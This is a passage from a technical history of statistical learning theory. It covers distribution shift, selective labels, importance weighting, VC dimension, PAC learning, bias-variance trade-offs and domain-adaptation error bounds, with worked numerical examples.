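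In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) repeated Meng's analysis for the 2024 election, using a survey that had matched each respondent to a random American adult with similar characteristics. For estimating Trump's vote, state samples of 85 to 4,222 people had effective sizes of only 12 to 22. Chooi left out the survey's final weights, which use the election result, so these figures reflect the error that remained after matching alone.

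### Three ways for the target to differ from the source

A poll estimates one number, but a model predicts a label y for each input x. The effect of a biased sample depends on what the bias changes. Here p denotes probabilities in the source distribution D, and p′ denotes probabilities in the target distribution D′.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same, so p′(y|x) = p(y|x). For example, a company might train a speech recogniser mostly on young speakers and sell it mostly to old ones. The correct transcript of a given recording is the same in both settings.

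In label shift, the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of inputs within each label does not, so p′(x|y) = p(x|y). Suppose that 30% of a clinic's patients have flu in winter, and that 80% of patients with flu have a fever, compared with 20% of the others. A winter patient with a fever then has flu with probability 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. If only 3% of patients have flu in summer and the fever rates stay the same, this probability falls to 0.024/(0.024 + 0.194), or 11%. A model fitted in winter will therefore greatly overestimate the probability of flu in summer patients with a fever.

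The relation between input and label can also change in ways that fit neither pattern, and researchers call this concept shift. For example, when a recession begins, borrowers default more often than borrowers with the same incomes and debts did the year before.

Unlabelled inputs from the target population aren't always enough to tell which shift has occurred. At the clinic, the share of patients with a fever falls from 38% in winter to 22% in summer, which either label shift or covariate shift could produce. A summer fever would mean an 11% chance of flu under label shift, but still 63% under covariate shift. Choosing between these figures requires some labelled summer patients or knowledge of what causes what.

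Among people with both a car and a telephone, Landon's supporters returned the *Digest*'s ballots at twice the rate of Roosevelt's. Selection therefore depended on the label, the candidate a person supported, so this was not a case of covariate shift with ownership as the input. Correcting the proportions of car and telephone owners in the sample would have left that bias in place.

### Labels that earlier decisions hide

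Sometimes the label is missing because of a decision that the model is meant to improve. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have failed to appear or committed another crime. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017.

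Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 600 with steady jobs and 400 without. A loan officer approves everyone with a steady job, interviews the rest, and approves the 100 who make the best impression. Of those 100, 90% repay. Of the 300 the officer rejects, only 60% would have repaid. The bank's records therefore show a 90% repayment rate for people without steady jobs, when the rate among all 400 would be 67.5%. A model trained on these records, using job status but not interview results, would approve all 400 and predict that 10% will default, when 32.5% would. Testing the model on a random part of the bank's records would seem to confirm the 10%.

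Sampling bias can reinforce itself when a model's decisions determine which outcomes are observed. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a lender that sees outcomes only for applicants who score above the current model's threshold. If the lender refits the model to those applicants alone, the old model's scores determine who is in the new model's training data. If the old model wrongly gave some group low scores, the error is hard to correct because the lender no longer sees whether members of that group would have repaid.

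Banks have long used reject inference to fill in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. It may give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones, or extrapolate from the accepted group (*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, 2021). In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi (2024) found that filling in labels improved credit-scoring models only modestly. Correcting the evaluation helped more, and using the corrected evaluation to set the acceptance rate raised estimated profit by about 8%.

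In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that when past decisions determine which outcomes are observed, standard corrections for selection often fail, even if the data include everything the decision-makers knew. If loan officers always refuse a certain kind of applicant, the data contain no outcomes for those applicants to reweight. They propose using cases on which experts consistently agree to fill in some of the missing labels, which helps only if the experts are right.

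A lender could avoid the problem by approving a random sample of all applicants and seeing who repays. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) calls a comparison on such a sample the "acid test" of reject inference, but a costly one, because the lender must make loans it expects to lose money on. Random decisions about bail or medical treatment would also raise ethical problems. Researchers therefore still have to judge new systems on data from the decisions those systems are meant to improve, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

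### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the error on the target can be worked out from source examples alone. Let ℓ(x) be the average loss of a model h on cases with input x. This is the same in both distributions, because the relation between input and label has not changed. The true error on the target is

L_D′(h) = Σ p′(x) ℓ(x),

where the sum covers all possible inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) gives

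L_D′(h) = Σ p(x) × [p′(x)/p(x)] × ℓ(x).

This is an average over the source distribution, with each case x weighted by w(x) = p′(x)/p(x). Multiplying the loss on each test example by its weight and averaging the results gives an estimate.

Suppose the speech company's test set has 1,000 recordings, 80% from young speakers and 20% from old ones, while its customers are 30% young and 70% old. The recogniser gets 5% of the young speakers' recordings wrong and 25% of the old speakers'. The ordinary test error is

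0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%.

The weights are 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for young speakers and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for old ones. The weighted estimate is

0.8 × 0.375 × 5% + 0.2 × 3.5 × 25% = 1.5% + 17.5% = 19%.

Customers should therefore expect about twice as many mistakes as the test set suggests.

Weighting removes the bias but increases random error, because the answer now depends mainly on 200 recordings. A standard formula from the statistician Leslie Kish gives the effective sample size as (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), which here is 1,000²/2,562.5 = 390, or 39% of the original. Kish's figure measures only the noise that unequal weights add, whereas Meng's effective sample size converts bias into an equivalent number of people. Kish's formula also assumes that losses are equally variable in both groups. In this example they vary more among old speakers, for whom the recogniser makes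 more mistakes, so the weighted test set is only as precise as a random sample of customers' recordings about a third its size.

The derivation assumes that the relation between input and label is the same in the source and the target, and that this holds for the x used in the weights. If the old speakers in the test set were healthy volunteers and many old customers have slurred speech, the 25% error rate does not apply to old customers, and weighting by age gives the wrong answer.

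The other assumption is overlap, which requires every kind of case in the target to occur in the source as well. If the test set had no old speakers, calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero. Even if 1% of the recordings came from old speakers, each of those recordings would have a weight of 70, and the effective sample size would fall to about 20 out of 1,000.

### Selection on unrecorded factors

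Economists had been working on the harder case, in which selection depends on something missing from the data. They wanted to know how schooling affects women's wages, but could observe wages only for women in paid work. Women who could earn unusually high wages, for reasons no survey recorded, were probably also more likely to take a job. James Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979) dealt with this by modelling how the sample was selected.

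Heckman's model has two equations. In the first, a woman's wage is a weighted sum of inputs such as schooling, plus an unrecorded part u. In the second, she works if a score a, computed from inputs such as her age and number of children, plus another unrecorded part v, is above zero. If u and v follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, and v has variance 1, then the average of u among working women is not zero but

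r × σ_u × λ(a), where λ(a) = φ(a)/Φ(a).

Here σ_u is the standard deviation of u, φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(a) is the probability that a woman with score a works. λ is 0.80 for women with a 50% chance of working, so the selection effect can be large, but only 0.05 for women with a 98% chance, because almost all of them work.

The method first estimates each woman's score, and from it her λ, using data on all the women, working or not. It then fits the wage equation to the working women, with λ as an extra input that accounts for the effect of selection.

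This can correct for unrecorded factors, which weighting cannot do, but it relies on the assumption of a normal distribution. It also works poorly when the same inputs determine both wages and employment, because λ is then close to a straight-line function of those inputs and the regression can hardly separate its effect from theirs. Economists therefore look for something that affects whether a woman works but not what she would earn. Having young children is a common choice, but a debatable one because it may also affect wages.

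### When weighting improves the model itself

Besides correcting an error estimate, weights can change which model a method picks, if the method minimises the weighted training error instead of the ordinary one. In *Improving Predictive Inference Under Covariate Shift by Weighting the Log-Likelihood Function* (2000), the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira worked out when this helps and introduced the term "covariate shift".

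Suppose the true relation is y = x², and a researcher fits a straight line by least squares. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is y = x − 1/6, which predicts 1.83 at x = 2, where the true value is 4. If the inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best line is y = 3x − 13/6, which predicts 3.83 at the same point. A researcher who needs predictions between 1 and 2, but whose sample lies mostly between 0 and 1, should therefore give most of the weight to the few examples above 1.

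If the researcher fits parabolas instead, the same curve is best in both ranges. Weighting then only adds noise, because there is no bias to remove. Shimodaira proved that, in large samples, the full weights p′(x)/p(x) give the best model for the target when the model class doesn't contain the true relation, and that unweighted fitting is best when it does. For cases in between, Shimodaira proposed raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1, chosen with a criterion like Akaike's.

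The weights are usually unknown. Estimating p and p′ separately is impractical for inputs as complex as recordings or images, and where p is close to zero, a small error in it causes a huge error in the ratio. Around 2007, researchers found ways to estimate the ratio directly, using unlabelled inputs from the target. Kernel mean matching, from Huang, Smola and colleagues, chooses weights so that the averages of many functions of the input match between the weighted source sample and the target sample. Sugiyama and colleagues instead fitted the ratio as a function of x, choosing the function that brings the weighted source distribution as close as possible to the target.

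A simpler approach is to train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. If it is trained on equal numbers of source and target inputs, the probability that an input x came from the target is p′(x)/(p(x) + p′(x)), and the odds are p′(x)/p(x). For an old speaker in the example, the probability is 0.7/0.9, or 78%, and the odds are 3.5, the same weight as before. If the classifier separates the samples perfectly, they do not overlap, and every estimated weight is zero or infinite.

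Ordinary cross-validation selects the model that performs best on the source data, but that model may not perform best on the target data. In 2007, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller adapted the method by multiplying each held-out loss by its weight.

### Reweighting the Digest poll

The *Digest* could have tried a correction of this kind, because its ballots also asked people how they had voted in 1932. In 2017 the statisticians Sharon Lohr and Michael Brick used those answers to reweight the poll. In *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, Chance, Kerr and Palmer later recomputed Lohr and Brick's results from the magazine's published figures.

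Among people who reported voting in 1932, 50.7% said they had voted Republican, but only 39.65% of actual voters had done so. Each person who reported voting Republican therefore gets a weight of 0.3965/0.507 = 0.782. Those who reported voting Democratic get a weight of 1.197, and those who reported no vote get smaller adjustments. These are importance weights, with the 1932 vote as the input x.

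With the weights, Roosevelt wins 26 states instead of 16 and 276 electoral votes instead of 161, enough to win the election. But his share of the two-party vote rises only from 42.9% to 49.7%, compared with the 62.5% he actually won (the calculation is in Runestone Academy's *Investigation 1.16*). The weighting removed about a third of the error, and it gave the right winner partly by luck, since it still put Landon slightly ahead in the popular vote.

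The remaining error suggests that the unchanged-relation assumption failed. The weights are right only if, among people who voted the same way in 1932, those who returned a ballot in 1936 had the same preferences as those who did not. If anger at Roosevelt led people to reply, former Roosevelt voters who had turned against him were more likely to reply than those who still supported him. Some people may also have misremembered their 1932 vote, and millions who voted in 1936 had not voted in 1932.

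Another correction subtracts the error that the same poll made last time. This would have failed in 1936 because the *Digest* had been accurate in 1932, when it overestimated the Republican share by an average of 0.3 points across the states, compared with 17.4 in 1936. Chance and colleagues found that the correction would have moved a net 35 electoral votes to Roosevelt but still predicted a Landon win. A similar correction worked well in 2024. Chooi used correlations from the 2016 election to correct the matched survey, and the typical error in its estimates of Trump's state vote shares fell from 13 points to 5. Voters' willingness to answer had changed little between those two elections, but a pollster could not have known that in advance.

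### Weights on networks that fit every example

Shimodaira's results suggest that weighting matters less as models become more flexible, and modern neural networks are flexible enough to fit all their training examples. If a network's loss is close to zero on every example, multiplying each loss by a positive weight leaves the total close to zero. The speech company could count each old speaker's recording ten times, but this would change little if the network already transcribes every training recording correctly, because it doesn't have to accept errors on young speakers to reduce errors on old ones.

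Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested importance weighting on several network designs and datasets. Weights changed the networks' predictions early in training, but the effect faded as training continued after the networks could separate the classes in the training data. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) gives a partial theoretical explanation. In linear models, weights affect how fast training converges, and they also affect the solution when no straight boundary can separate the classes. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same fading in experiments with separable artificial data, where the boundary settled midway between the classes whatever the weights.

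Importance weights can still correct an error estimate on held-out cases, because the network has not fitted those cases. For training, Byrd and Lipton found that the weights regained some influence when they added a penalty on large network parameters, since the network then had to balance fitting the data against keeping its parameters small. They were not satisfied with this remedy. The size of the penalty then controls how much the weights matter, and the theory of importance weighting does not specify what size to choose.

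## Error bounds that hold for any distribution (1968–1998)

Akaike's criterion works only for models that assign probabilities to data, and cross-validation gives an estimate for one dataset that has already been collected. In the 1960s two mathematicians in Moscow, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, wanted a guarantee they could state before collecting any data, and that would hold for every source distribution D, assuming only that the examples are i.i.d.

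According to Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013), learning machines were a popular subject at Moscow's Institute of Automation and Remote Control, but researchers supported them with various separate mathematical arguments. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had drafted a general result by July 1966. They announced it in a three-page note in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971.

### From one model to a million

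Suppose someone picks a model h before seeing any data. Its training error on n examples is an average of n independent zeros and ones, each with mean L_D(h). Hoeffding's inequality, in its two-sided form, limits how far such an average can stray:

P(|L_S(h) − L_D(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

This does not apply to a model chosen for its low training error, for the same reason that the best-scoring of 20 coin-toss classifiers seems better than chance. The solution is to require that training error be close to true error for every candidate at once, a property called uniform convergence. The two errors are then close for the chosen model, however the method chose it.

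For M candidates, the union bound is enough. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability that any of the M training errors is off by ε or more is at most 2M e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of failure we are willing to accept, and solving for ε gives the margin

ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model and 3.0 points for a million models. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the number of models, M, only through a logarithm.

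Neural networks have far more candidates than that. A network is a chain of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the result. Training adjusts the weights. With a million weights stored in 32 bits each, there are 2^32,000,000 possible networks. The logarithm of that number is about 22 million, which gives a margin of about 3,300 percentage points. The bound is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 1.1 billion examples.

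### Counting labellings instead of models

The union bound gives no useful limit when there are infinitely many candidate models, such as all the straight lines that divide a plane in two. But these lines can label a finite sample in only finitely many ways. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, therefore counted labellings instead of models. Their growth function m(r) is the largest number of different labellings that a class of models can give to r points.

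If each model labels the points on a line 1 up to some threshold and 0 beyond it, then m(r) = r + 1, because the labels depend only on where the threshold falls among the r points. If each model divides the plane with a line and labels either side 1, then m(r) = r² − r + 2. If the class can label any open set 1, then m(r) = 2^r, the largest possible value.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that m(r) either equals 2^r for every r or never exceeds r^k + 1, where k is the first sample size at which the class fails to produce all 2^k labellings. They left the proof out of their 1968 note for lack of space. Norbert Sauer later proved a sharper version after Paul Erdős mentioned the question on a visit to Calgary. Sauer told Bottou that he did not remember in what context Erdős said the question had come up.

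The remaining obstacle was that the true error depends on all possible inputs, not only those in the sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis got around it in four steps.

1. Imagine a second sample of n examples from D. If some model's training error is more than ε from its true error, then at least half the time its error on the second sample is more than ε/2 from its error on the first. So it is enough to bound the difference between the two samples.
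2. Put the 2n examples together and deal them at random into two halves. Because the examples are i.i.d., this changes no probabilities.
3. For any one labelling, the chance that its error rates on the two halves differ by more than ε/2 is at most 2e^(−nε²/8).
4. The class can produce at most m(2n) labellings of the 2n examples, so the union bound applies to them. Doubling the result to allow for the first step gives

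P(some model's two errors differ by more than ε) ≤ 4 m(2n) e^(−nε²/8).

If m grows only as a power of n, the exponential term shrinks faster than m grows, and the probability goes to zero whatever D is. Lines in the plane are an infinite class, but with 10,000 examples m(20,000) is about 400 million, which gives a finite margin of 13.9 points. This margin is much larger than the gap normally seen with such a simple class, because the inequality has to hold for the worst possible D and is crude in several places.

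### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class of models shatters a set of points if it can give them every possible labelling. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

Lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. If three points form a triangle, a line can produce all eight labellings. Two of these put every point on the same side, and the other six separate one point from the other two. For any four points, at least one labelling is impossible. If the points form a convex quadrilateral, a line cannot separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, a line cannot separate it from all three. If three of the points lie on one line, no line can separate the middle one from the outer two.

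Lines in the plane have three adjustable parameters and VC dimension 3, but the two numbers are not always equal. Sterkenburg's *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2026) repeats an example from Vapnik in which a model with one parameter has infinite VC dimension. The model, whose only parameter is α, labels x as 1 if sin(αx) is positive and 0 otherwise. Setting α = 101π gives the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 the labels 1, 0 and 1, because the sines of 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π are positive, negative and positive. The same construction works for any number of such points and any labels, with a suitably large α.

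A class has uniform convergence for every distribution D if and only if its VC dimension d is finite, a result known as the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. When d is finite, the margin is at most a constant times √((d + ln(1/δ))/n).

Uniform convergence also justifies picking the model with the lowest training error. Call that model h_S and the best model in the class h*. If every training error is within ε of the true error, then

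L_D(h_S) ≤ L_S(h_S) + ε ≤ L_S(h*) + ε ≤ L_D(h*) + 2ε.

To see why the VC dimension must be finite, suppose a class shatters sets of every size. It then shatters some set of 2n points. Suppose also that D is uniform over these points and that each point's label is set by a coin toss. A sample of n examples misses at least half the points, and any method gets half of those wrong on average, so its expected true error is at least 25%. Yet some model in the class labels all 2n points correctly. This is the no-free-lunch argument again, restricted to labellings that the class can produce.

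The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for all distributions at once. For a single distribution D, Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that a weaker condition is enough. Uniform convergence holds exactly when the expected logarithm of the number of labellings the class can give to a sample of n points from D, divided by n, goes to zero as n grows. Uniform convergence can therefore hold for some distributions even when the class has infinite VC dimension, but someone who does not know D cannot check whether it does.

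### Valiant's definition of learning

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant reached a similar idea from the theory of computation. A learner with 10,000 examples may need longer than the age of the universe to find the best model, so Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, required that learning take a feasible number of steps.

A class of rules is now usually called PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if there is an algorithm that, for every distribution and every true rule in the class, returns with probability at least 1 − δ a model with true error at most ε. The number of examples and computing steps may grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. Valiant's original, narrower version covered logical rules and used one parameter for both ε and δ. The learner received random examples only of cases where the rule was true, but could ask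 an "oracle" about other cases.

Valiant illustrated the statistical part with an urn holding ten types of marble. Suppose we want a random sample in which the missing types together make up less than 1% of the urn. Valiant's bound shows that about 2,900 draws are enough to succeed with 99% probability. We may miss several rare types, but we are then unlikely to draw them later. The argument holds whatever the proportions of the types, provided that later draws come from the same urn.

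The limit on computing time rules out classes that the VC dimension would allow. Valiant used ciphers as evidence. A good cipher is easy to compute for someone with the key, but an attacker cannot even approximate it from a feasible number of examples in a feasible time. If such ciphers exist, some rules that are easy to compute are not learnable. Finding the right circuit would take too long, even though there would be enough data, because there are finitely many small circuits and the union bound applies to them.

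In 1986 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues connected the two lines of work by showing that, if computing time is ignored, the classes learnable in Valiant's sense are those with finite VC dimension.

### Structural risk minimisation

These results favour small classes, but a class can be too small to contain a good model. The true error of the chosen model is the sum of the approximation error, which is the true error of the best model in the class, and the estimation error, which is how much worse the chosen model is than that best one. The bounds control only the estimation error. Minimising capacity alone would lead to a class with a single model, which leaves nothing to learn from the data.

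In 1974 Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed a way of choosing the class from the data, called structural risk minimisation. Before seeing any examples, the researcher lists classes of increasing capacity, such as polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives class i a weight w_i, with the weights summing to at most 1. The weights divide the allowed risk of failure δ among the classes, so that all the bounds hold together with probability 1 − δ. The researcher then picks the model that minimises

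L_S(h) + c √((d_i + ln(1/w_i) + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where d_i is the VC dimension of the class that h belongs to and c is a constant.

Suppose there are 10,000 examples, δ is 0.05 and c is 1. Three classes have VC dimensions of 10, 100 and 1,000, weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and lowest training errors of 15%, 6% and 4%. Their penalties are 3.7, 10.2 and 31.7 points, which bring the totals to 18.7%, 16.2% and 35.7%, so the method selects the second class. The third class's training error is two points lower than the second's, but its penalty is 21.5 points higher.

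Sterkenburg uses this rule to defend Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. On this account, researchers accept a somewhat worse fit in return for a guarantee, and they need not believe that the truth is simple. The argument is sound, but how good the guarantee is depends on whether an early class in the researcher's list contains a good model. The penalty is also set for the worst case over all distributions, so the rule can select a class that is too small for the D at hand. Cross-validation can avoid this because it uses held-out data from D.

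### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

Statisticians describe the same conflict by asking how a fitted model would change if they drew the sample again. The best-known account for neural networks is *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992).

Let f(x) be the average outcome for input x, and let g_S(x) be the prediction of a model fitted to the sample S. Let ḡ(x) be the average of these predictions over all possible samples of the same size. For a new outcome y,

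y − g_S(x) = [y − f(x)] + [f(x) − ḡ(x)] + [ḡ(x) − g_S(x)].

Now square both sides and average over new outcomes and over samples. The first bracket averages to zero and is independent of the sample, the second is a constant, and the third averages to zero over samples. All the cross terms therefore vanish, leaving

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance.

The noise is the variance of y around f(x), which no model can remove. The bias is the difference between the average prediction and f(x). The variance measures how much the prediction changes from one training sample to another.

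Caruana, Lawrence and Giles, in *Overfitting in Neural Nets* (2000), give an example small enough to work out. The inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 20, and each outcome is sin(x/3) plus random noise spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25. Least squares fits polynomials of different orders to these 21 points. The table gives the average squared errors, and its last column is for fresh outcomes at the same inputs.

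| Order of polynomial | Training error | Noise | Bias² | Variance | Error on fresh outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.289 | 0.021 | 0.271 | 0.003 | 0.295 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 0.021 | 0.000 | 0.021 | 0.042 |

Training error falls all the way down the table, while the error on fresh outcomes falls and then rises. Plotting the error on fresh outcomes against the order of the polynomial gives the U-shaped curve found in many textbooks. A parabola cannot follow a full wave, so its error is nearly all bias. Beyond order 5, hardly any bias is left to remove, and each extra coefficient only adds variance.

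The table understates how poorly the order-20 polynomial predicts. The polynomial has 21 coefficients, so it passes through all 21 noisy points and can swing wildly between them. At x = 0.5, its prediction varies across samples with a standard deviation of about 370, although the sine curve stays between −1 and 1.

Geman and colleagues accepted that flexible methods could work on limited problems. At General Motors, for example, a decision-tree method had cut the scrap rate by more than 75%, using data on 470 castings and 80 process variables. But for tasks such as vision and speech, they expected flexible models to need impossibly large training sets, and thought only carefully designed biases could bring the variance down. Yann LeCun and colleagues had followed similar advice in 1989 when they designed a network to read handwritten digits. In a passage Sterkenburg quotes, they wrote that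 they aimed to cut the network's free parameters as far as they could without losing too much computational power, and cited the VC dimension as a reason.

The decomposition is an identity, so no experiment can refute it. The U shape also requires variance to keep rising as models become more flexible. This happens for least-squares polynomials with up to as many coefficients as data points, but the decomposition doesn't imply it for every kind of model, and large networks did not follow this pattern in later experiments.

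### Giving up fit for stability

Researchers can reduce variance without choosing a smaller class. Explicit regularisation adds a term to the training objective that penalises some kinds of model. The commonest version minimises

L_S + λ × (sum of the squared weights),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Network researchers call it weight decay, because it shrinks every weight a little at each training step.

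Suppose a single coefficient has a true value of 1, and its least-squares estimate is right on average but has a variance of 1, so its expected squared error is also 1. A penalty that halves the estimate introduces a bias of 1/2, which adds 0.25 to the error, but cuts the variance to 0.25, so the total error falls to 0.5. The estimate improves even though it fits the training data less closely. If the variance had been only 0.01, halving the estimate would have raised the error from 0.01 to about 0.25. The right penalty strength λ therefore depends on how noisy the data are, and people usually choose it by cross-validation.

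In *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (1991), Krogh and Hertz analysed weight decay in networks whose output is a linear function of the input. They found that this penalty removes the parts of the weights that the training data do not determine and, at the right size, also reduces the effect of label noise.

Early stopping gets a similar result by cutting training short. The researcher starts with small weights, adjusts them step by step to reduce the training error, and monitors the error on held-out examples. When the held-out error begins to rise, the researcher stops and keeps the weights that gave the lowest held-out error. In the example with one coefficient, suppose training starts at zero and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to the least-squares value. After seven steps the coefficient is 52% of the way there, so stopping then has almost the same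 effect as the penalty that halves it.

Caruana and colleagues trained a network with 800 hidden units (units between the input and the output) to pronounce English text, and compared its predictions during training with those of the best smaller networks. Its predictions were closest first to those of the best network with 10 hidden units, then 25, then 50, and so on. Stopping early therefore gave roughly the model that a smaller network would have learned, so a network's nominal size was a poor guide to its capacity in practice.

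### Networks that should have overfitted

By the early 1990s, people training networks were noticing that the overfitting they expected often did not happen. Caruana and colleagues trace the first report to Martin and Pittman, whose 1991 work on hand-printed letters and digits found "only marginal and inconsistent indications" that limiting capacity helped.

Their own experiments supported this. On the 21 noisy points of the sine curve, a network with 151 weights, about seven times the number of points, gave a good fit without early stopping. They then trained networks with about 500 to 100,000 parameters on seven tasks, using only 100 to 1,000 examples for each. The largest networks did slightly worse than smaller ones on just three of the seven tasks. A network that was slightly too small usually did worse than one that was far too big.

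These networks could still overfit, and some small ones overfitted badly when trained for too long. This is a problem for the idea that limited capacity is enough to prevent overfitting. The training algorithm also affected how much a network overfitted. On another artificial curve, conjugate gradient, a faster algorithm, reached a lower training error than the usual step-by-step method but overfitted much more. Both algorithms searched the same class of networks, so no bound based on the VC dimension of that class could explain the difference.

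In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman listed questions about neural networks that he thought were largely unanswered. The first was "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?" He also asked what the effective number of parameters is and when to stop training. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) quote the list in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* and consider it still relevant.

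In *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (1998), Peter Bartlett, then at the Australian National University, pointed out that networks often did well with far fewer examples than weights, although existing theory suggested that the number of examples should grow at least in proportion to the number of weights. He gave a partial explanation by proving that if the weights are small enough, the guarantee depends on their size rather than their number.

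A network outputs a number whose sign gives the predicted class. The proof also uses the number's size, which the VC dimension does not take into account. Training usually pushes the output well away from zero, so the network classifies many examples correctly by a wide margin. Bartlett counted a training example as correct only if the output had the right sign and was at least some distance γ from zero. He then replaced the VC dimension with the fat-shattering dimension, for which a class shatters a set of points only if it can produce every labelling with a margin of at least γ at each point. The output of a network with small weights changes slowly as its inputs change, so such networks cannot do this for many points, however many units they have.

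For a network with one hidden layer, let A be the largest total size of the weights going into any unit. In the conference version, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, Bartlett showed that the fat-shattering dimension grows at most in proportion to A⁶/γ⁴, ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on the inputs. Adding hidden units does not change this bound as long as A stays the same, but doubling A multiplies it by 64. For deeper networks, the power of A is higher.

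Bartlett called this a plausible explanation, and it supported weight decay and early stopping, since both keep weights small. Caruana and colleagues found that conjugate gradient typically produced larger weights than the standard method, which also fits the theory. However, the bound is very weak as a numerical guarantee. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, its margin exceeds 100% once the fat-shattering dimension reaches 19. Bartlett had identified a quantity that probably matters, but the formula could not predict a real network's error. Later researchers tried other measures, including bounds based on how far a network can be compressed.

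### What the bounds assume

The guarantees hold for any D, but only if the researcher fixes the class, or the list of classes, before looking at the data. Someone who tries one kind of model, dislikes the result and moves on to another has searched a larger class than the one used in the formula. The examples must also be independent, so 10,000 nearly identical frames from one video do not count as 10,000 examples.

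The 95% in such a guarantee refers to the sampling procedure, in that at least 95% of samples would give training errors within the margin. This does not by itself mean that a particular fitted model, with a particular training error, has a 95% chance of being within the margin. Sterkenburg notes that this conclusion takes a further step of reasoning.

The most important assumption is that new cases come from the same distribution as the sample. "Any distribution" means that D can be anything, provided it stays the same. The bounds limit the generalisation gap, L_D − L_S, but not L_D′ − L_D, the further change in error on the target distribution D′. Choosing a class with a lower VC dimension does not bound that further change either.

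In the papaya example, the true error at the harbour was 4% with the larger sample. This guarantees only that the island-wide error is at most 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 100% = 28%. Even calculating this bound requires knowing that the hill variety makes up a quarter of the island's papayas, which no harbour sample could show.

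## Models that fail outside their own dataset (2006–2026)

The guarantees of Vapnik and Chervonenkis do not cover distribution shift, and importance weighting corrects for it only if the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. In the 2000s researchers looked for a more general bound on error when the distribution changes. From about 2011 they also measured how much accuracy models lose on data that somebody else collected, and the losses were often large.

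### A bound for a second distribution

Suppose a company fits a spam filter to its current users' e-mail and then gives it to a new user, whose messages nobody has labelled. The first bound for this situation came in 2006 from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. The version usually cited is from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every model h in a class,

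L_D′(h) ≤ L_D(h) + Δ + λ.

L_D(h) is the model's true error on the source distribution. Δ is a distance between the source inputs and the target inputs. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between the fraction of source inputs on which the two models disagree and the fraction of target inputs on which they disagree. λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single model in the class can achieve.

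The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the model that achieves λ.

1. If h mislabels a target case, then either h* mislabels it too or the two models disagree on it. So L_D′(h) is at most L_D′(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of Δ, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus Δ.
3. When two models disagree on a source case, at least one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement on the source is at most L_D(h) + L_D(h*).

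Adding these up gives the bound, because L_D(h*) + L_D′(h*) = λ.

The first papaya model had a true error of 8% at the harbour. A quarter of the island's papayas are of the hill variety, which nobody sells at the harbour. If hill papayas look so different that two models in the class can disagree on all of them and on nothing else, Δ is 25 percentage points. If the best single model has an error of 3% at the harbour and 5% island-wide, λ is 3 + 5 = 8 points. The bound is then 8 + 25 + 8 = 41%, while the first model's actual island-wide error is 20%.

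Researchers can estimate the first term from labelled source examples alone. Δ depends only on inputs, so they can estimate it without target labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the best such classifier has an error rate of E on an equal mixture of the two, the estimate is 1 − 2E, which is 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 1 if it is perfect. The guarantee must also include an allowance for sampling error, which is about 32 percentage points for classifiers that are straight lines in the plane, with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence.

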